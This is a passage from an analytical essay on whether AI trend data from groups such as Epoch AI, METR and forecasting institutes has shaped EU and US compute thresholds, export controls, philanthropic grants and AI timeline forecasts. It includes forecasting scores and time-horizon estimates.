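Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023. The end of 2024 is a better test, because they had left it out of the fit. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ and Epoch had found 24, although they had supplied the size of that year's largest model. They think their medians are probably too low, since Epoch's list leaves out obscure models. But the list also includes some models outside the EU's reach, such as those that companies offer only in China.

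The forecast for late 2026 is 77 models above 10²⁵ and 24 above 10²⁶. Epoch's projection of about 30 above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 is similar, but it used the same database, so it does little to confirm the forecast. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that people expected tens of models to cross 10²⁵ in the coming months, which is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 32 more during the year.

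The actual number of models above 10²⁶ is harder to establish because it requires guesses about companies that publish little. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models from that year fell below the threshold, which showed how far off such guesses might be.

Politics can also limit the influence of forecasts like this one. Kumar and Manning took their 10²⁶ figure from the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule of January 2025. In May, less than three weeks after they published, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

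### Advice to raise the EU's threshold

Trend researchers had a more direct route to the Commission through the study that Sevilla co-wrote. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts to advise the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published six of their studies that October to inform how the EU applies the Act. The studies' editors said that the advice was the experts' own and not the Commission's position.

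Erben and colleagues relied heavily on Epoch's work. They took the growth rate of training compute from Epoch, used its database to forecast the number of models, and used entries in that database to compare methods of measuring compute. They recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because the lower threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They argued that a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close scrutiny, and they wanted the regulator to review the threshold twice a year.

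They saw reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous, and regulators can examine only a limited number of models, which are reasons to raise it. They gave most weight to the regulators' limits. They also said they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

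The regulators' own forecast was a poor guide to their workload. Their estimates of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, made for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to plan staffing around. Kumar and Manning's range of 51 to 119 for the end of 2026 is far more useful, if their assumptions hold.

Another option was to set the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Epoch's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵. Kumar and Manning estimate that this rule would cover about 15 new models a year, within the 10 to 20 that the advisers wanted. However, Erben and colleagues worried that developers could not plan around a changing threshold, and that the leading companies might time their announcements to shift it.

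Anthropic's disclosure raises a problem for the main recommendation. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10²⁶, and if Anthropic counts compute as the EU does, some record-setting models of 2026 would have escaped the presumption of systemic risk, though the Commission could still have designated them individually. Erben and colleagues had warned in general terms that efficiency gains might outpace the growth in compute, though they thought compute was still growing faster. Following the trend-based advice of 2025 would have saved regulators work, but it might have made them slower to examine some of the models that most needed it.

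How much this matters depends on what a threshold is for. Lennart Heim, one of the co-authors, and Leonie Koessler had argued in 2024 that compute is a good initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. It is acceptable for a filter to catch some harmless models if the closer look takes little work. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, which favours a low threshold, provided that the regulator has enough staff to examine the extra models.

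### What the Commission did with the advice

In July 2025 the European Commission issued its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover who has to comply with the rules. According to the guidelines, officials took the expert pool's input into account. The pool's advice could have influenced the guidelines because the Commission received it before issuing them, although the studies were published afterwards. Comparing the advice with the guidelines gives an idea of how much influence it had.

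| Question | Advice from Erben and colleagues | The Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| What compute counts? | Everything that directly updates the model's parameters, with exceptions only on clear criteria | Everything that adds to the model's abilities, with a list of exceptions |
| How should developers estimate it? | From the hardware and from the model's size, reporting both | By any sound method |
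| How exact must the estimate be? | Allow some margin of error | Within 30% |
| Where should the threshold be? | 10²⁶ FLOP | Still 10²⁵ FLOP |
| How often should regulators review it? | Twice a year | When necessary |

The Commission most closely matched the advice on how to count compute. It gives developers the same two formulas that Epoch uses, one based on the hardware and the other on the size of the model and its training data. But the Commission calls both formulas widely used and cites a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others for the second, so the overlap could easily have arisen without Epoch.

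The 30% margin also limits how useful outside data is for enforcement. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods' estimates can differ by a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs, and Epoch's "Confident" label allows errors of up to a factor of three. Public estimates can therefore alert a regulator to a developer that has probably crossed the threshold without reporting it, but the regulator needs the company's own records to decide a case close to the threshold.

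Compute data did change one number in the guidelines, the threshold the Commission uses as a simple test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. When the Commission consulted the public on a proposed threshold in spring 2025, its examples included several models below 10²³ FLOP. Officials later dropped those examples because universities and nonprofits had trained the models purely for research, and raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP.

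They justified the new figure with compute estimates for eight unnamed models of around a billion parameters. One had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so its estimated training compute was 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another took 370,000 hours on H100 chips to train, which at 50% utilisation comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimates for the other six fell in between.

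In this case, the documents give both the earlier and later thresholds and cite compute estimates as the reason for the change. It is the clearest case in this record of such data changing a legal threshold. However, the officials needed only published model details and a few multiplications, so it is little evidence of whether a specialist institute was necessary. The threshold also matters less for severe risks than 10²⁵ does, because developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk mainly have to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and summarise their training data.

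The Commission is legally required to amend the 10²⁵ compute threshold when that is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In February 2026 it put a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The figure is still 10²⁵ in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, even though lawmakers had just amended other parts of the Act.

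On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break these rules. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. If Kumar and Manning's median is right, that is about one person for every two models by the end of 2026 and fewer than one for every four by the end of 2028. Some of those models fall outside the Act, and not every model needs a full evaluation, but the staffing problem that trend researchers warned of in 2025 is real. Their warnings may have helped to get a review onto the Commission's list, but had not led to a new threshold by July.

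### Laws in the American states

California used a different method, a revenue test, to keep the number of regulated companies small. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10²⁶ threshold and a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the state later switched to a revenue test like California's.

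Both states used the 10²⁶ threshold from the revoked federal order, which suggests that they borrowed it rather than working out their own. The revenue test makes model forecasts less important, because few developers will earn $500 million a year however many models pass 10²⁶ by 2028. It also lets a small company with a dangerous model escape the heaviest duties.

Trend data may matter more in future decisions about thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. Unlike the EU's choice in 2023, this decision is still open. It depends directly on how much compute the most capable models take, which trends researchers measure, and Anthropic's latest figures suggest that the 10²⁶ threshold may already be too high.

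### Chips through Malaysia

Trend data could also influence US export controls, which aim to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Epoch's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, October 2026) compares the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The imports were priced at $80,000 to $150,000 per server, as AI servers are, which implies roughly 25,000 to 47,000 machines.

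Elliot Stewart acknowledged in Epoch's newsletter that the gap of about $3.2 billion does not prove smuggling. Countries often leave goods in transit out of their export figures, while the buyer's customs office may still record the country the goods came through. A smuggler who mislabels servers produces the same gap, and Epoch argues that the pattern resembles established smuggling cases.

A week after the newsletter came out, Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 servers with advanced AI chips at the country's main airport. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), someone had declared them as electrical components and planned to send them on to another Asian country without a permit. This supports Epoch's interpretation of the trade data, because the shipment passed through a free-trade zone under a false label. But the shipment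 amounts to less than half a percent of the gap, so it can't confirm the size of the estimate.

Epoch probably did not prompt the seizure, despite the timing. Malaysia had required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025. Customs officers had already seized 72 servers in June 2026 and suspected the same syndicate. They found the October shipment during an inspection and, in Fortune's account, mentioned no outside analysis.

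Malaysia's response in November also has a more obvious cause. The trade ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported imported chips and working with Singapore and the United States. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) linked the announcement to the scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job, and to investigations of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

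Officials could have found Epoch's estimate of the scale of the problem by then. Showing that it had an effect would require evidence that an investigator, an official writing a licensing rule or a senator at the December 2026 hearing on Nvidia relied on the $3 billion figure and took a step that the Megaspeed affair would not have prompted anyway.

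## Whether trend data steers grants and priorities, according to its users

Regulators publish drafts and explain their choices, so outsiders can sometimes check what influenced them. Charitable funders, research groups and AI companies rarely do this, so evidence on whether trend data steers their grants and priorities comes mostly from their own statements. The largest collection of these is in Epoch AI's (2026) report on its 2025 impact.

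### What Epoch's users reported

Epoch counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports during 2025, twice as many as the year before, while its spending rose by 70% to $5 million. But attention can come from people with little interest in AI risk. Epoch chose four mentions to illustrate its influence: a Federal Reserve note on AI competition, a Financial Times article on the race for computing capacity, an International Energy Agency report on energy, and a forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Only the last was mainly about the kind of AI development that worries safety researchers.

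Epoch also asked users of its research how it had supported their work that year, and published ten of the replies. The table sorts them by the strength of the influence they describe.

| Strength | Who | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Read, trusted or cited | Six people, mostly at policy institutes | Citing Epoch often, using its material in talks, describing AI trends more accurately, turning its figures into flashcards |
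| Used as an input | Luke Muehlhauser, Eli Lifland, Philip Fox, Rohin Shah | Putting Epoch's figures or methods into an analysis that could affect a decision |
| Changed a decision | Nobody | |

Muehlhauser's reply is the most relevant to grants. He helps run AI governance funding at Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and called AI timelines "a key crux" for its AI grantmaking strategy. Coefficient was updating its analysis of timelines and often took numbers for it from Epoch's reports. But Muehlhauser did not name a number that changed the estimate or a grant that depended on it. Even if better data shifted Coefficient's median date by a year, the funder may have made the same grants.

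Lifland, whose group, the AI Futures Project, produced *AI 2027*, described the use that is easiest to trace. The group took the recent rate of software progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index and used it as a parameter in a new model of when advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it would improve afterwards ("takeoff"). The model produces another forecast, so the data affects AI risk only if somebody acts on that forecast.

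Fox works at the KIRA Center, which wrote a report on Germany's AI compute strategy. The report relied heavily on Epoch's database of chip clusters to compare German capacity with the rest of the world, which would have been hard without such a database. The report informed conversations with senior policymakers, but Fox did not mention what they did afterwards. A country can also want more computing power for reasons unrelated to safety.

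Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, came closest to reporting an effect on decisions. DeepMind uses the "Rosetta Stone", a method that puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale, to understand its unreleased models. Shah wrote that this "supports a wide variety of decision-making". Some of those decisions may concern safety, and others presumably concern products. DeepMind was also extending the method to forecast dangerous abilities, but Shah was not yet sure the company would use the result. DeepMind commissioned the method and its researchers helped develop it, so the company might well have built something similar without Epoch.

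### What testimonials leave out

Epoch surveyed people "who benefit from our work" and asked how the research had helped. Someone who had read the research and changed nothing would have had little reason to answer. Epoch chose which answers to print, and it used the same report to ask for $3 million in donations, so it was unlikely to include replies from people who had looked at the data and kept their plans. It did not publish how many people it had asked.

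Some of these users also have ties to Epoch. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.96 million in its first year, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*. Google DeepMind paid for several projects in 2025. Stanford's AI Index, whose staff one respondent described as extensive users, commissioned some of Epoch's analysis. The replies may still be accurate, and a funder that uses the data it paid for has shown some confidence in it, but people tend to speak well of work they chose to support.

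The replies are still better evidence of use than praise is. In 2022 Epoch published a comment from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who admired its careful analysis of trends but did not mention using it for anything. The 2025 replies include names, employers and specific uses, so a colleague could contradict them. Shah also admits doubt about the dangerous-abilities work, which makes the rest of that reply more believable.

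A recorded change of plan would be much stronger evidence. Coefficient could write down, before seeing new data, that it intends to spend 30% of its AI budget on projects that produce results within two years, and that it would raise the share to 50% if the largest training runs kept growing more than fourfold a year. Its later grants would then show whether the growth figure had any effect. Even a dated memo with the old estimate, the new estimate and the grants that changed would be enough. The European Commission provided this kind of evidence when it raised its threshold for general-purpose models and explained why. Payment is weaker evidence than either kind of record, but better than a testimonial. Epoch carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, and its paying clients included the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. They presumably expected to use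 the answers, but the payments don't show how.

### The dispute over funding forecasting

Researchers in judgmental forecasting, who ask people for probabilities, have been under more pressure than Epoch to prove that they change decisions. The pressure increased in 2026, when Marcus Abramovitch posted *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with money and careers. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year and had earned five figures on real-money markets. Someone with that record would gain status if forecasting turned out to be useful, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss. Abramovitch also works at Mechanize, an AI start-up, and considers that work very important for AI safety.

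The post put the effective altruism movement's charitable spending on forecasting at close to $100 million. For that sum, Abramovitch argued, donors should be able to point to a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision about something they care about. Other causes can show results: hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, and AI bills that passed or nearly did. Abramovitch compared forecasting's supporters to blockchain enthusiasts, who began with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. If forecasts were really useful, Abramovitch argued, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but instead they paid for platforms, tournaments and software. Abramovitch suspected that the money kept flowing because forecasting is an enjoyable game that lets people feel productive while they move a market from 57% to 53%,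 and argued that even donors who fund long shots in the hope of a few big successes should stop when the successes don't come.

The $100 million is a rough total from the funder's spreadsheets, and at least one entry was wrong. The Swift Centre replied that it had never received millions in grants and earned most of its money from clients. Another commenter estimated that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of the money meant for AI and the long-term future, and only if projects such as *AI 2027* and METR are counted.

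In reply, Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, shared many of the concerns but listed decisions that the institute's work had informed, including AI companies' policies on what safeguards stronger models need. Rosenberg wrote that the institute had also advised senior US national security officials and done commissioned research for Coefficient's grantmaking, and that much of this had to stay confidential.

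The best public example is a grant programme from Coefficient, then still called Open Philanthropy, that invited proposals for better AI benchmarks. Its public write-up cites the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and people told the institute that the tournament had played a role in the programme's conception. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and gave probabilities. They predicted that AI models would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, and their answers suggested that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects.

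Unlike the replies Epoch printed, this account links a finding to a particular spending decision and explains why one would lead to the other. It is still second-hand, and Rosenberg claimed only that the tournament "partially inspired" the programme. The funder could have noticed independently that existing tests were becoming too easy for models. The example is also awkward for trends research, because it concerns a forecast that the usual trend measures would soon become less informative.

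Other participants offered examples from outside the institute. One said forecasting work on cultured meat had plausibly improved the use of millions of dollars in animal welfare grants, because the researchers found the technology harder than its supporters hoped. Another doubted that the work had moved opinion in the right direction. The Swift Centre's representative said it was advising a British minister's team, and argued that funders had paid for platforms and research but neglected this kind of applied work. If so, the poor record partly reflects funders' choices.

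Critics did not accept these answers as proof. In the later discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, one wrote that it isn't enough to report that forecasts "informed" a policy, and that the institute had never shown whether its influence was good or bad. Rosenberg agreed with the point about evidence, and said the institute shows its confidential cases to its funders, who judge their value. That is a real check because the funders can stop paying, but outsiders can't repeat it, and a funder that has already spent millions may be inclined to find the cases convincing. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the cases.

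One commenter also questioned whether the influence on companies' safeguards was good. The commenter thought that the companies' policies were weak or ignored, and that superforecasters, whose estimates of the extinction risk from AI seemed far too low to the commenter, could have made them worse. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Without the details, a reader can't tell who is right.

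Eva Vivalt, an economist who helps run a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, proposed a way to put numbers on the hidden cases. An evaluator would find out what share of an organisation's budget passes through teams that use forecasts, then how far the forecasts move that money:

money moved = budget × share that forecasts inform × fraction of that share they redirect

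Vivalt was confident that organisations interested in forecasts together spend over $100 billion a year, but expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and redirected 1% of what they informed, they would move $10 million a year. If the redirected money did 20% more good, the gain would be worth $2 million. If forecasts informed 10% of the spending instead, the gain would be $20 million. Coefficient's dedicated forecasting fund gave out $15.9 million in 2025, so whether the gain exceeds that funding depends on shares that nobody has measured. Abramovitch distrusted calculations that multiply tiny fractions by huge numbers. Vivalt answered that an evaluator can track these quantities, and is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would be better evidence than either side has offered so far.

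Coefficient has since closed the forecasting fund. That seems to support the critics, though Coefficient can still pay for forecasting from its other funds, where such grants would presumably compete with other ways of reaching the same goal. Abramovitch expected it to keep giving at least $5 million a year.

### How far the criticism reaches trends research

Rosenberg argued that the institute's work was most fairly compared with that of organisations that measure things for the public, such as Epoch and Our World in Data. Their benefits are spread thinly over many users and hard to trace. On that comparison, the central complaint about the institute also applies to Epoch, which has many users but whose own survey found no decision that Epoch's work had demonstrably improved.

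Other parts of the criticism don't apply well to Epoch. It doesn't run a betting game, and it spent $5 million in 2025, less than a third of what Coefficient's forecasting fund gave out. Its measurements are also useful to people who never read forecasts. Abramovitch accepted that an organisation such as Our World in Data could count citations and visits towards its impact, and Epoch does well by that standard. But a funder that wants to reduce AI risk needs the kinds of evidence listed further down the table.

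The complaint about needless precision does apply to trend data. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, who is also a superforecaster, knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. Similarly, few funders would act differently if training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, though an office that enforces a compute threshold may care about the difference. Epoch probably helps grantmakers more by establishing that growth is very fast, or by noticing when it stops, than by refining the rate.

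One critic said that Rosenberg's defence would have little left without its AI examples, and concluded that the institute should compete with everything else in AI safety, where the standard for funding is higher. Rosenberg accepted the comparison but argued that measuring AI deserves its own share of the money, alongside governance and technical research. Epoch relies on the same argument. Past results alone can't settle the argument, because a funder has to decide what the next grant would achieve, and even a wasteful programme may contain one good project.

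Lifland, whose group uses Epoch's index, took a middle position in the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. Lifland agreed that tournament-style forecasting had a poor record so far, and was more enthusiastic about long investigations that give people a new way to think about a problem. Lifland has also run yearly surveys in which hundreds of people predict AI progress, to compare reality with expectations and find out who predicts well, but called the decision to run the 2026 survey borderline. The investigations Lifland preferred included those Open Philanthropy published about AI. The best-known of these is the closest thing to a test of whether a quantitative model can steer a large funder.

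### A timelines report and its funder

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive. Cotra defined this as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30%. At that rate the world economy would more than double in four years.

Cotra first estimated how much training compute such a system would have needed with the methods of 2020, using comparisons from biology. The estimates then fall over time as methods improve, while the compute that a developer can afford rises. The transformative system becomes possible when the two meet. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a long online argument about the report, reproduced the main assumptions:

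| Comparison | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Years for better methods to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| A human's learning over a lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 |
| A brain-sized network trained on short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 |
| A brain-sized network trained on medium-length tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 |
| A brain-sized network trained on long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 |
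| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 |

Cotra weighted these possibilities and arrived at a median date of about 2050. The comparisons span a factor of ten trillion, so the weights matter a great deal. Current trend data makes the point clearer. By mid-2025, the short-task requirement would have fallen to about 2.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 5,600 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the requirement shrinks by a factor of 1.26, the gap closes in

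log(5,600) ÷ log(5 × 1.26) ≈ 4.7 years

or early in 2030. With threefold growth, it closes around the start of 2032. Switching to the long-task row, at fivefold growth, moves the date to late 2037. (This is a simplification of Cotra's model, and fivefold growth may not last.) The measured quantity, growth in compute, shifts the answer by under two years, while the choice of comparison, which is a judgment, shifts it by more than seven. When Muehlhauser reports that Epoch supplies parameter values, much depends on which parameters they are.

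In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) charged that reports like Cotra's had misled Open Philanthropy. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sought money from the funder. He argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long and its estimate of the risk of AI ruin too low, and that these badly founded beliefs controlled its grants and crowded out better ones in public. He also cited a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk at about 5%. He said Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that the two reports represented its view and would determine MIRI's chances of funding. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and said that evidence that staff had been free to disagree would not count.

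People who replied on LessWrong conceded part of the charge. Shah, who had worked at an academic centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin would be about right if one had to attribute beliefs to the organisation around 2020. But he thought these beliefs made little difference to its grants for technical research. People can influence the outcome more easily if AI arrives soon and is dangerous, so funders tend to plan for that case even when they think it unlikely.

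Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, made the same argument and cited a 2016 document by Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Karnofsky wrote that he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and that he would otherwise have given the cause a lower priority. Unlike the testimonials, this document ties a probability to a commitment and dates from the time of the decision. It also predates Cotra's report by four years, so the report can't have caused the original commitment and could only have affected later grants.

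Karnofsky also replied that until 2022 he spent significant time asking what the funder should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He thought a 10 to 50% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031 and accepts that others were more accurate, but he denies that a better forecast would have led to better grants. Many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy work, which he thinks would have been a mistake.

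The example of the funder with two plans shows when this defence works. Suppose again that a matched plan yields 10 units and a mismatched one 4, but that results count *k* times as much if timelines are short, because early work then has more influence. The short-timelines plan is better if the probability of short timelines exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). At a probability of 25%, results in the short scenario have to count more than three times as much, and at 10%, more than nine times. So a funder could hold a 30-year median and still act as though AI were close, but at the low end of Karnofsky's range it would have to value early work very highly. Open Philanthropy could also divide its money between plans, and a longer median would then reduce the short-timelines plan's share without eliminating it.

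Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared the funder to an expert on a sinking ship who tells the passengers that there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week. He argued that a funder that thinks disaster is distant and unlikely will pay for cautious papers even when it sets money aside for the urgent case, and that applicants will learn what it likes to hear. Shah, by contrast, recalled that an Open Philanthropy employee had refused to tell him their opinion on a question because they did not want grantees to copy it. Each account is little more than one person's experience, and most of the people best placed to know had worked for the funder or received its money.

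Timelines may also have had little to do with MIRI's funding. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. If that is right, the funder was worried about its reputation among academics, and a better forecast would not have increased the grant.

The report may not have represented the people around Open Philanthropy well either. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, remembered its circle as generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. In 2017 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, ran an exercise in which eight people there, himself included, gave their median dates. These ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a midpoint of 2034. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but would not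 say so in public for fear of drawing more competitors into AI. Such private beliefs could have steered grants while the published report drew the attention. That would make it hard to establish from documents either the influence Yudkowsky alleges or the influence the defenders describe.

No one has shown that the 2050 estimate was wrong by Cotra's own definition, either. The economist Matthew Barnett noted that her definition is demanding and put his own median at around 2045. Whether compute-based models predict AI progress well is a separate question from whether this one influenced any funding.

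The clearest documented influence of Cotra's model was on another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author on *AI 2027*. He changed the values he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thought this proved that the method was empty, since a model that yields 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in must be reflecting that person's intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be partly right, because the spreadsheet did not settle the date but Kokotajlo learned from it which assumptions the date depended on.

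Cotra now sits on Epoch's board, as does Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's later compute-based report, which gave shorter timelines. Coefficient takes numbers for its new timelines analysis from Epoch. Because the people who build these models overlap with the people who supply their data, agreement between Coefficient's estimates and Epoch's would add little confidence in either.

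## Whether trend data makes AI timelines more accurate

Checking dated forecasts against events gives better evidence of their accuracy than agreement among forecasters does.

A forecaster gives a probability to a statement that will be clearly true or false by a certain date, such as that an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. After that date, a scorer compares the probability with the outcome. A common measure for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the two, so a lower score is better. An event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. If an AI won the medal, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance would score (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it a 50% chance would score 0.25.

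Forecasters can score well on easy questions without skill, so researchers compare them with simple rules, such as assuming that nothing will change or extending the existing trend. Extending the trend is usually the harder rule to beat in AI, because benchmark scores rarely stay the same.

Nobody can score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 until it arrives or 2050 passes. Researchers instead score forecasts of what benchmark results, company revenue and similar quantities will be in a few years. Someone who does well on those may still be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive.

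### Experts against simple rules

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions to resolve. On AI, both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
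|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were, however, too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

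Across all 38 questions, individual participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but did not beat the no-change rule or the extended trend. The median of their forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it beat the no-change rule only weakly and did not beat the extended trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, so these results don't settle how well extending the trend alone would have done on the AI questions.

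The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so it can track how individuals change their minds. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss is smaller than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four previous leaders had together solved three of them, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers added two.

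In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

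People often quote 2050 without saying that it assumes AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the even-odds date to the late 2050s, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%.

The panel's forecasts have shifted slightly in the direction its misses would suggest. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

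Older surveys are a reason to be careful with any such date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median forecast moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The change may reflect real progress, or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The panel's date of 2050 is 24 years away, which is within that range.

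### METR's time horizon

The trend that people most often cite in arguments about timelines is METR's time horizon. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains it, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success to task length. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

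probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where *k* determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a *k* of about 0.8. On that curve it would succeed at about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so it does not have an even chance at each two-hour task.

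METR first published the trend in March 2025, and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that the pace since 2024 might be closer to one doubling every three to five months, though it had few models to go on. The longest horizon at that point was about 50 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending both lines from there gives a simple test:

| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
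|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 2 h 10 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h 2 min | 3 h 58 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 h 36 min | 6 h 7 min | about 12 h |

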